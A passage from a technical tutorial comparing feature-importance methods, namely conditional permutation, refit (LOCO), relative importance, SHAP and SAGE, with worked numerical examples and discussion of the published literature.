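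### Shuffling among similar cases

With conditional shuffling, a January day in the bicycle data no longer gets an August temperature. The day keeps its season, humidity and other features, and its new temperature comes from a day that resembles it in those respects. Ideally, the analyst draws the new value $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given all the other features $X_{-j}$, without using the target. Conditional permutation importance is the resulting rise in loss:

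$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

Strobl and colleagues developed their version for random forests, where the trees' splits divide the feature space into cells and observations in the same cell count as similar. Like Breiman's original score, theirs compares each tree's accuracy before and after a shuffle, but it shuffles the feature's values only within cells defined by the other features.

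The score depends on the width of the cells. In the small example, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling $X_1$ freely gives a score of 2. Shuffling it separately within the lower and upper halves of $X_2$ gives 0.97, and shuffling within quarters gives 0.61. As the cells get narrower, the score approaches 0.38, which is twice the variance of $X_1$ that remains once $X_2$ is known ($1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$). But a cell with only one row leaves nothing to shuffle, so a finite dataset limits how narrow the cells can be.

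The ideal redraw prevents extrapolation because the altered rows have the same distribution as real ones. Under the previous section's model $g$, which has the extra term $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each had a permutation importance of 4.97. With conditional shuffling, each scores 0.38 under both $g$ and $f$. In the exact-copy example, where $f = x_1 - x_2$, $X_2$ determines $X_1$, so the redraw returns the old value and the score is 0 instead of 2.

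### A different question

$X_3$ still scores 2, so the three-way tie has become 0.38, 0.38 and 2, even though the model still gives all three features the same weight. Conditional shuffling has removed the extrapolation, but it has also changed what the score measures.

The simulation that Strobl and colleagues used to motivate their method shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The target is a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. All features have a variance of 1, and the first four have correlations of 0.9 with each other. An exact model would produce these scores:

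| Feature | Coefficient | Correlated with others | Free shuffle | Conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 5 | yes | 50 | 6.6 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | yes | 8 | 1.1 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | −5 | no | 50 | 50 |
| $X_7$ | −2 | no | 8 | 8 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

The conditional score ranks $X_7$ above $X_1$, although the coefficient of $X_1$ is two and a half times as large. This ranking is correct as a measure of what each feature adds to the others, but wrong as a ranking by coefficient. Strobl and colleagues write that their score reflects each feature's "true impact" more reliably, which holds only if impact is defined conditionally.

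A later letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, is more cautious. It says that a high score for a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one is "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance, though it may surprise people who are used to regression coefficients. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* likewise says that whether the higher scores of correlated features count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics these scores may be useful, since correlation between neighbouring markers can help locate the variant that matters.

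Conditional shuffling also doesn't remove one cause of inflated scores, which Strobl and colleagues found in how forests choose splits: they tend to split on correlated features. A tree's first split depends only on marginal associations, so $X_4$, with a coefficient of zero, can look almost as useful as $X_1$. When several candidate features were available at each split, trees split first on $X_3$ and $X_4$ more often than even on $X_5$ and $X_6$. This tendency was weaker across all splits but didn't disappear. They left the splitting rule unchanged because it lets trees be built with little computation.

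### Training again without the feature

Refit importance takes more computing, because the analyst trains the model again, with the same procedure, for each feature that she deletes. With $\hat f_{-j}$ for the model retrained without feature $j$, and with both losses measured on new data, the score is

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big].$$

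For the 12 features of the bicycle data, this requires 13 trained models.

In the small example, the best model without $X_1$ is $1.9x_2 + x_3$. It misses only the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ can't predict, which has a variance of 0.19, so the loss rises from 1 to 1.19. Without $X_3$ the loss rises to 2. The refit scores for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are therefore 0.19, 0.19 and 1. The full model explains 82.8% of the variance of $Y$, the model without $X_1$ explains 79.5%, and the model without $X_3$ explains 65.5%.

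These scores are exactly half the conditional ones. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the ideal predictor under squared error. The retrained model in effect replaces the missing value with the best guess of it, whereas a redraw adds random variation around that guess, which doubles the expected squared error of the replacement. Averaging the predictions over ten redraws of $X_1$ before computing the loss gives a score of 0.209, which approaches 0.19 as the number of redraws grows.

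Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to treat shuffling and refitting as incomparable families of methods. They are responding to Christoph Molnar's claim that conditional shuffling describes the model at hand, while refitting describes the learning algorithm. Both positions seem right, but in different situations. The two scores measure the same thing only to the extent that the models are close to ideal. Suppose training had produced the sparser model $1.9x_1 + x_3$, which ignores $X_2$ and has a loss of 1.19. Redrawing $X_1$ given the other features raises this model's loss by 0.72, but retraining without $X_1$ does not raise the loss, because the new model can use $X_2$ in the same way.

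### Choosing the comparison

Most practical questions don't involve all the other features. The doctor with the biomarkers, for example, may ask only whether a few specific ones could replace another. For such questions König and colleagues proposed relative feature importance in 2021. The analyst chooses a set $G$ of features, and the redraw preserves the relation to those features only:

$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_G), \qquad \tilde X_j \perp (Y, X_R) \mid X_G.$$

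Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $X_R$ are the features outside $G$ other than $X_j$. If $G$ is empty, this is ordinary permutation importance, and if $G$ contains all the other features, it is the conditional version. In the small example, $X_1$ scores 0.38 relative to $X_2$ and 2 relative to $X_3$.

The score relative to $X_3$ again relies on implausible rows, because the redraw separates $X_1$ from $X_2$. Refitting avoids this by training one model on $G$ alone and another on $G$ plus the feature, then comparing their losses. Adding $X_1$ reduces the loss by 0.19 when $G$ contains only $X_2$, and by 3.61 when it contains only $X_3$.

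### Two strong features with scores near zero

An analyst who saw refit scores of 0.19, 0.19 and 1 might decide to save money by no longer collecting the two lowest-scoring features. The loss would then rise from 1 to 4.8, not to the 1.38 she might expect from adding the two scores. Both scores are correct, but each measures the effect of removing one feature when the refitted model can still use the other.

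Stronger correlation makes this worse. At a correlation of 0.99, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would score 0.02 each, while removing both would increase the error by 3.98. Free shuffling has a related problem. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, which showed that genes can look unimportant when different combinations of them predict the disease.

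One can avoid the trap by scoring features in groups. For a group $S$, one deletes all its columns, retrains once and records the rise in loss:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_S = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-S}(X_{-S}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big].$$

The analyst can also shuffle features as a group, moving the values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ between rows as a pair, which preserves the relation between them.

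| Removed | Free shuffle | Conditional shuffle | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

The last row shows that the pair carries most of the predictive information, but not how to divide the credit between the two features. The analyst also has to choose the groups. If she puts the season in one group and the month in another, both groups may score low, because each can largely replace the other. The Shapley value instead averages a feature's contribution over all possible sets of other features.

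### What each result permits one to conclude

Ewald and colleagues worked out which statements about the data each score supports. In the table, an optimal model is one with the lowest possible loss, and "single-feature score" is how much one feature reduces the loss on its own.

| Outcome | Assumption | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance is not 0 | Feature is independent of the others, given the target | Marginal association |
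| Permutation importance is 0 | Optimal model under cross-entropy; feature is independent of the others, both overall and given the target | No marginal association |
| Single-feature score is not 0 | Optimal models under squared error or cross-entropy | Marginal association |
| Single-feature score is 0 | Optimal models under cross-entropy | No marginal association |
| Conditional importance is not 0 | None | Association given all other features |
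| Conditional importance is 0 | Optimal model under cross-entropy | No association given all other features |
| Refit importance is not 0 | Optimal models under squared error or cross-entropy | Association given all other features |
| Refit importance is 0 | Optimal models under cross-entropy | No association given all other features |
| Importance relative to $G$ is not 0 | Feature is independent of the features outside $G$, given $G$ and the target | Association given $G$ |
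| Importance relative to $G$ is 0 | Optimal model under cross-entropy; feature is independent of the features outside $G$, both given $G$ alone and given $G$ and the target | No association given $G$ |

Squared error is missing from the rows about zeros because it overlooks features that affect only the spread of the target.

The most striking entry is "None". If a feature adds nothing to the others, a row with a redrawn value follows the same distribution as a real row, target included. Every model, good or bad, therefore has the same expected loss on both, so a difference in expected loss proves that the feature adds something. This holds only if the value is redrawn from the true conditional distribution, which an analyst with real data can only estimate.

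### Bicycles and a cancelling term

The data scientist with the bicycle data can now interpret her second ranking, which is by refit importance. Ewald and colleagues conclude that each feature with a non-zero refit score is associated with rentals given all the other features, and they name weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday.

This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The rule for refit scores assumes optimal models, and nobody knows whether a forest with default settings and a typical error of 623 rentals a day is close to optimal. Estimated scores are also almost never exactly zero, so a short bar may be noise. The paper is also inconsistent about the features, because its introduction puts humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six of both rankings, but neither is on the later list. Only season and temperature appear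 in both.

Their simulation with five features is a cleaner test because the formula is known. Besides $X_1$ and its close copy $X_2$, which are unrelated to the target, it has two independent features, $X_3$ and $X_5$, and a looser copy of $X_3$, called $X_4$. The target is

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \varepsilon.$$

Permutation importance assigned importance to $X_1$ and $X_2$ because of the spurious term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Ewald and colleagues report this error for the linear model but not for the random forest they trained on the same rows, although the forest was less accurate. Permutation importance also missed $X_3$, which has a marginal association with the target through $X_4$, presumably because the models relied on $X_4$ directly. The single-feature score correctly identified $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$.

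Conditional shuffling and refitting both singled out $X_5$ and gave no importance to $X_1$ and $X_2$. The cancelling term doesn't distort the conditional shuffling scores because a redrawn $X_1$ stays so close to $X_2$ that the term's two parts still cancel.

Ewald and colleagues describe $X_5$ as the only feature with a conditional association. By their formula, $X_4$ also has one, because $X_3$ is not an exact copy of it. If the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1, as the test error suggests, the ideal refit score is about 0.02 for $X_4$ and 2.01 for $X_5$. On a chart scaled to the longest bar, $X_4$ is barely visible, although it appears in two of the formula's three terms.

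### One more model

The 2021 journal version of Hooker and Mentch's paper has a subtitle that ends "there is no free variable importance". Unrestricted shuffling needs only the model being explained, while conditional shuffling and refitting need at least one more model, whose errors affect the score.

For conditional shuffling, the additional model describes how a feature depends on the others. If this model estimated the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the exact-copy example as 0.9 instead of 1, the redrawn values would no longer match $X_2$, and $X_1$ would score 0.2 instead of 0, although it has no connection with the target. The same kind of error also inflates scores, though by less, when relevant features are correlated but not identical. If the analyst estimated the correlation in the small example as 0.8 instead of 0.9, $X_1$ would score 0.56 instead of 0.38.

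For refitting, the additional model is the retrained one, and the analyst has to trust that it uses the remaining features about as well as possible. If it does worse for an unrelated reason, such as settings that suited the full set of features but not the reduced one, the deleted feature will look more important than it is. Ewald and colleagues consider it unclear which method is better in practice. It is reasonable to choose conditional shuffling when the relationship between the features is easier to learn than their relationship to the target, and refitting when the reverse is true.

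### Why no test works in every case

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that no useful statistical test can avoid both assumptions and simply check whether a feature adds anything to the others. The theorem concerns continuous quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, where $Z$ would be the other features. Suppose a test wrongly reports a conditional association at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. Then it also detects any real conditional association at most 5% of the time, however large the sample is. The same holds for any other error rate.

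An analyst who insisted on such a guarantee could detect that $X$ matters no better than by ignoring the data and declaring that it matters at random 5% of the time. This is because a continuous $Z$ has infinitely many decimal places, and the distant ones could encode the value of $X$ exactly, in which case $X$ adds nothing to $Z$. A finite sample from such a distribution is practically indistinguishable from one in which $X$ does matter. The problem doesn't arise if $Z$ takes only a few values, because the analyst can then compare cases with the same $Z$.

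In practice, people rule out unusual data distributions by assuming, for example, that they know how the features are distributed, or that the relationships are smooth enough for a regression to learn from the available data. These assumptions are often reasonable, but a p-value for a conditional score is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and collecting more data doesn't remove the need for one.

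### Samplers and tests in current software

The R package that *xplainfi* describes offers four ways to redraw a feature, each with its own assumption or cost.

| Sampler | Suitable features | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | numerical | assumes that all features jointly follow a normal distribution |
| Conditional inference trees | numerical and categorical | relies on trees to find similar cases |
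| Adversarial random forests | numerical and categorical | slow and needs a lot of memory |
| Knockoffs | mostly numerical | works only for conditional permutation importance |

The choice of sampler affects the results. On the bicycle data, *xplainfi* and the Python package fippy agreed closely on permutation importance but gave different conditional scores to the year and the working-day indicator, probably because the two packages implement the Gaussian sampler slightly differently and neither feature is close to Gaussian.

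Before computing a p-value or a margin of error, the analyst has to decide whether it should refer to one fitted model, to the models that a training procedure produces from samples of a given size, or to the best possible predictor. For a fitted model, the analyst compares the losses on individual test rows. For a training procedure, the analyst repeatedly splits the data and retrains, then corrects the margin of error for the overlap between training sets. *xplainfi* recommends about 15 splits and describes the resulting intervals as improved but still imperfect. The best possible predictor is unknown, so analysts approximate it with a carefully tuned model or a combination of several models.

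A worked example in *xplainfi* shows why this decision matters. The target is $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$ at 0.8, and $X_4$ is unrelated to the other variables. With 5,000 rows and a random forest, conditional shuffling with knockoffs gave $X_1$ a score of 3.06 and $X_3$ a score of 1.87, close to the 2.88 and 2 that an exact model would produce. The two irrelevant features had p-values of 0.11 and 0.40, so the test correctly didn't flag them.

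Refit importance gave $X_4$ a score of 0.004, compared with 0.75 for $X_1$, but with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. The test compares two particular forests, and the one retrained without $X_4$ was slightly worse. This does not show that $X_4$ is associated with the target, and in fact it is not. The loss of accuracy probably came from a default setting that lets each split choose between two random candidates when there are four features, but allows only one when there are three. If so, the forest would have lost accuracy whichever column the analyst deleted.

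### How well refitting recovers the truth

Simulations can show how large such errors are because the true importance is known. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* compared six prediction methods in 48 settings, with 50 simulated datasets for each. The settings varied the number of rows (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of features (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the formula for the target. Two of the methods were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that take a new dataset's rows as context instead of fitting parameters to them. Three were versions of gradient boosting, and one was the elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients.

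The design deliberately included difficult cases. Some features came in redundant pairs that entered the formula through their average. With a linear formula and a correlation of 0.9, each member of a pair has an importance of 0.90 on its own but only 0.05 once its partner is available. Other features were proxies, which are correlated with a relevant feature but don't appear in the formula, so their true refit importance is exactly zero.

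One measure of error is the share of total absolute refit importance that a method assigns to features whose true importance is zero.

| Formula for the target | Tabular foundation models | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6% | 14–17% | 1% |
| Nonlinear, without interactions | 11% | 17–18% | 13% |
| Products of two features only | 21–22% | 29–36% | 52% |

So when the target consisted of interactions, even the better methods gave about a fifth of the importance to features that should have received none. The elastic net was the best method for the linear formula and the worst for products, which it cannot represent. Its ranking of the features for products was unrelated to the true one.

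The foundation models also ordered the features more accurately than the boosted trees did. But the boosted trees were better at identifying which features mattered when the data had 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made of products. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the scoring procedure was given the number of features to select.

Some of the foundation models' advantage may come from how the study retrained the other methods. To save computing time, it tuned the boosted trees once on all the features and reused those settings, including the number of trees, for every model with a feature missing. Settings that suit 50 features may not suit 49, and they suit a single feature even less. According to the study, separate tuning might have changed the comparison. Analysts who compute refit importance on their own data must also either tune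 each reduced model separately or accept scores that partly reflect poor tuning.

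## Averaging Shapley values into a global ranking

Refit importance gives overlapping features low scores because each can replace the other. The Shapley value treats such features differently. It is the average of what a player adds to a game when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a café has one cook and two waiters, and earns 600 euros a day if the cook and at least one waiter come to work, and nothing otherwise. The café loses 600 euros if the cook stays at home and nothing if one waiter does, so the equivalent of a refit score would be 600 for the cook and 0 for each waiter. Now let the three arrive in random order, and credit the 600 euros to the person whose arrival allows the café to open. In four of the six possible orders, that person is the cook, who arrives second or third. In the other two, the cook arrives first and the next waiter gets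 the credit. On average, the cook gets 400 euros and each waiter gets 100.

If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ can earn and there are $d$ players in total, player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Under the Shapley value, the shares sum to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. It is the only rule with these properties that is also additive, meaning that a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. These properties are a large part of its appeal for explaining models. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions whether the additivity requirement means much, and quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically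 convenient".

### From single predictions to a ranking

Explaining a prediction this way means treating the features as the players. The value $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when it has only the features in $S$, and a feature's share is its SHAP value. If the bicycle forest predicts 6,000 rentals for a warm day and 4,500 on average, the SHAP values of the 12 features for that day sum to 1,500.

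Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 for single predictions. To get a global score, analysts compute SHAP values for many rows and average their absolute sizes:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

Mean absolute SHAP scores a feature by averaging the absolute values of its Shapley values across predictions. Without the absolute values, a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others by the same amount would score about zero.

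*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific papers that use this score. One selected the top 20 of 48 medical variables for predicting physiological age. Another, on brain images and alcohol misuse, classed features as most significant if they scored at least twice the average. Scientists often mention that they could discard low-ranked features, but they are careful about doing so.

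Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) built such a ranking in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*. Lipid nanoparticles are tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells, for example in COVID-19 vaccines. Most of them end up in the liver when injected into the bloodstream, and the researchers wanted to know which properties send them elsewhere. They collected 476 formulations from 81 publications and described each by 808 features, mostly chemical properties of the ingredients. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model to predict whether a formulation accumulates mainly in the liver. Then they ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value on the held-out fifth of the data, and sorted them by median rank across the three models.

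Mehradfar and colleagues describe the agreement among the highest-ranked features as substantial, but some of these features rank very differently across the models. A measure of molecular complexity ranked 735th in the logistic regression, 9th in the forest and 6th in the boosting model, and 7th overall. Three more of the overall top 20 ranked 735th in the regression. A rank of 735 is the average for 147 features tied for last place, presumably because the regression's penalty set their coefficients to zero.

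Overlap between features affects these rankings too. Two of the top 20 features count amide groups (a common chemical unit) in the same ingredient. The logistic regression gave them equal scores, the forest ranked them 2nd and 11th, and the boosting model ranked them 36th and 92nd. Neither feature's rank alone shows how much the amide groups matter to a model.

The ranking was useful for prediction. When Mehradfar and colleagues retrained the models on the top 20 features, the forest's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random liver formulation above a random non-liver one) stayed at 0.866. The boosting model's AUC fell from 0.874 to 0.851, and the regression's from 0.839 to 0.724. So 20 features are nearly enough for the tree models. The other 788 may still be informative, since many of them could carry the same information as the 20.

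### What the model predicts without a feature

The value $v(S)$ depends on which of the two ways of filling in missing features the analyst chooses. Marginal filling, which is true to the model, ignores the features in $S$, while conditional filling, which is true to the data, takes them into account. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the missing features,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

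If the season is winter and everything else is missing, marginal filling averages the forest's predictions over temperatures from the whole year, while conditional filling uses only winter temperatures.

Users of SHAP software can easily overlook this choice. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the missing values from the marginal distribution, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A user who reads only the definition would expect different numbers from those KernelSHAP returns.

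In the small example, the model is $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. With marginal filling, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient times its deviation from the mean, which here is $x_j$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so all three features score 0.80.

With conditional filling, $X_1$ gets more credit when it joins before $X_2$, because it also provides a guess of $X_2$. The expected prediction then changes from 0 to $1.9x_1$. If $X_2$ is already present, the prediction changes from $1.9x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$, so $X_1$ adds only $x_1 - 0.9x_2$. $X_3$ is independent and doesn't affect either step. The average is

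$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.9x_1) + \tfrac12(x_1 - 0.9x_2) = 1.45x_1 - 0.45x_2.$$

This has a variance of about 1.13, which gives a mean absolute SHAP of 0.85. By symmetry, $X_2$ also scores 0.85, while $X_3$ stays at 0.80.

The two choices differ much more for the sparser model $1.9x_1 + x_3$, which doesn't use $X_2$.

| Model | Filling | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | marginal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
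| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | conditional | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| $1.9x_1 + x_3$ | marginal | 1.52 | 0 | 0.80 |
| $1.9x_1 + x_3$ | conditional | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Conditional filling gives $X_2$ a score of 0.68, even though changing $X_2$ never changes the prediction. $X_2$ gets credit because, when it is added first, its value helps estimate $X_1$ and therefore the prediction.

Chen and colleagues showed the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, although it wasn't an input to the model, conditional filling gave it some of the credit and reduced the other features' shares, because it is correlated with them.

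### The case for each choice

Marginal filling is better suited to explaining a particular model, because a feature that the model ignores scores zero. Chen and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with rankings based on marginal filling. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore confirms what marginal filling measures but doesn't independently show that applicants benefit from it.

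Chen and colleagues' gene experiment is a better test of conditional filling, because the correct answer doesn't follow from either definition. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso regression, which tends to drop redundant genes, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal filling at each position in the ranking, because it also credits a dropped gene that is correlated with one the lasso kept. An elastic net tends to keep correlated genes together, so it spreads the credit among them even with marginal filling. A biologist may therefore be able to solve the problem by choosing a different model.

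Kumar and colleagues consider the choice between marginal and conditional filling a dilemma. Marginal filling carries the same risk of extrapolation as shuffling. Conditional filling requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of present ones, and the 12 features of the bicycle data have 4,096 such sets. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also lists this estimation as a disadvantage and describes the debate over when to use each type as ongoing.

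Even with perfect estimates, conditional filling has another problem, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrate with a redundant feature. Suppose the analyst with the three-feature model adds an exact copy of $X_2$ to the list of features she wants to explain. The model's predictions don't change. But $X_1$ joined before $X_2$ in half of the orders, and it now joins before both $X_2$ and the copy in a third of them, so its score falls from 0.85 to 0.64. $X_2$ and the copy score 0.53 each. $X_3$ still scores 0.80 and moves from last place to first.

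Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects, so a feature that only copies its cause would get no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about causes. They conclude that the Shapley value is unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance.

Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that the Shapley value has no single correct version for models by arguing that each version suits a different purpose. This doesn't answer the objection about copies, because an analyst with good reasons to use conditional filling still has to decide which features to include, and that decision can reverse the ranking.

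### A feature with a SHAP value of zero in every row

With marginal filling, a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value can also be zero at every data point when the predictions at those points depend on it, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

In their example, the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features, with nothing in the middle or in the corners. Marginal filling combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The function's values there affect the SHAP values on the ring but no actual prediction, so one can choose them freely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the plane into a grid and used linear programming to choose the function's values. They required the first feature's SHAP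 value to be zero everywhere on the ring, and maximised the difference between the function's values at two points with the same second coordinate.

They also found examples on a grid of nine cells with data in only four, and one can write down a function of this kind by hand. Let the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let the model be

$$f = x_1 - 4x_1x_2^2.$$

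At each of these points one coordinate is 0, so the second term vanishes and the prediction equals $x_1$. The first feature therefore determines every prediction on the data. With no features included, the expected prediction is 0. To compute the SHAP value of $X_1$ at (1, 0) when $X_1$ is added first, marginal filling averages $f(1, x_2)$ over the values of $x_2$. Half of these values are 0, where $f$ is 1, and the other half are 1 or −1, where $f$ is −3, so the average is −1 and $X_1$ contributes −1. If $X_2$ is added first, the expected prediction stays at 0, and adding $X_1$ then raises it to 1. The SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, −1 and 1, which is 0. The same happens at (−1, 0) with the signs reversed, and at the other two points both contributions are 0.

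Mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Someone who discarded the first feature could no longer tell a prediction of 1 from a prediction of −1.

The example shows that SHAP values on the data alone can't rule out a false zero, though it doesn't show how often real rankings contain one. This function is artificial, and training would rarely produce such an exact cancellation by chance, but somebody could arrange one deliberately to hide a model's use of a protected attribute.

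### Shuffling every column first

The SHAP value of the first feature in this example is $-2x_1x_2^2$. It is zero at all four data points, but −2 at (1, 1), where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose computing SHAP values on what they call the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that each feature takes in the data, whether or not the combination itself occurs. For these four points, the extended support is a grid of nine points.

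They prove that a model ignores a feature everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. The proof writes the SHAP value as a difference of two averages,

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f.$$

$A_i f$ averages the expected predictions for groups that include feature $i$, and $B_i f$ averages those for groups that don't. $B_i f$ can't depend on $x_i$, because filling in the missing features averages it out. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so it can't depend on $x_i$ either. The difficult step is to show that $f$ itself then doesn't depend on $x_i$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by proving that $A_i$ is invertible and that its inverse maps any function that doesn't depend on $x_i$ to another that doesn't.

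In practice, the analyst shuffles every column of the dataset independently, runs unmodified KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute SHAP values. In the four-point example, this raises the first feature's score from 0 to 0.5. In the example with $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the scores stay at 0.80 because each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature.

Shuffling all the columns creates the unrealistic rows that make permutation importance unreliable, but they are useful here because the question is whether the function uses the feature at all. A function that ignores the feature also ignores it on unrealistic rows, so testing on them can't make an ignored feature look used. Marginal filling also relies on the function's values at unrealistic points, and a cancellation can go unnoticed only if the analyst doesn't check those points. The shuffled score is still unsuitable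 for learning about the world, since a large value may reflect behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

Scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a result about small ones. Suppose a model has $d$ features and predictions between 0 and 1, and one feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that doesn't use the feature is less than $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar bound, with an additional error term, holds for KernelSHAP even if it approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

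The bound is weak when there are many features. Always predicting one half already guarantees a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. This is about 0.0017 for 12 features and about 0.0000004 for the 808 features of the nanoparticle study. The bound also averages over shuffled rows, so the error can be larger on real rows if they make up a small part of the extended distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already use SHAP to remove features, and don't recommend it as a first choice.

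### Sharing out the loss

Mean absolute SHAP describes how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not this makes them more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley value to the loss instead. Their score, called SAGE, shares out the reduction in loss that the model achieves compared with always predicting its average output. The value of a group of features is

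$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \mathbb{E}[f(X)])\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big],$$

where $f_S$ is the model's expected prediction with conditional filling.

In the small example, adding $X_1$ reduces the loss by 3.61 if $X_2$ has not been added yet and by 0.19 if it has. These are the single-feature score and the refit score of $X_1$, and its SAGE value is their average, 1.9. $X_2$ also gets 1.9, and $X_3$ gets 1. The three SAGE values sum to 4.8, the model's entire reduction in loss. The single-feature scores sum to more than this, and the refit scores sum to less.

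The difference between dividing predictions among features and dividing loss among them is clearest for the useless model $f = x_1$, whose target is independent of $X_1$. The feature's permutation importance is 0 and its mean absolute SHAP is 0.80, but its SAGE value is −1 because using it makes the predictions worse.

SAGE scores also depend on how missing features are filled in. For the sparser model $1.9x_1 + x_3$, conditional filling gives $X_2$ a SAGE value of 1.79, almost as much as the 1.82 for $X_1$, although the model never uses $X_2$. With marginal filling, $X_1$ gets 3.61 and $X_2$ gets 0. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional filling and say that credit for unused features may be desirable in some cases. But their practical algorithm samples from the marginal distribution, which they acknowledge makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information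 in each feature less.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns against using any global Shapley score to select features. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, and the small example provides another. The two features with the highest SAGE values, $X_1$ and $X_2$, together reduce the loss by 3.8, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ together reduce it by 4.61.

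### When local and global scores disagree

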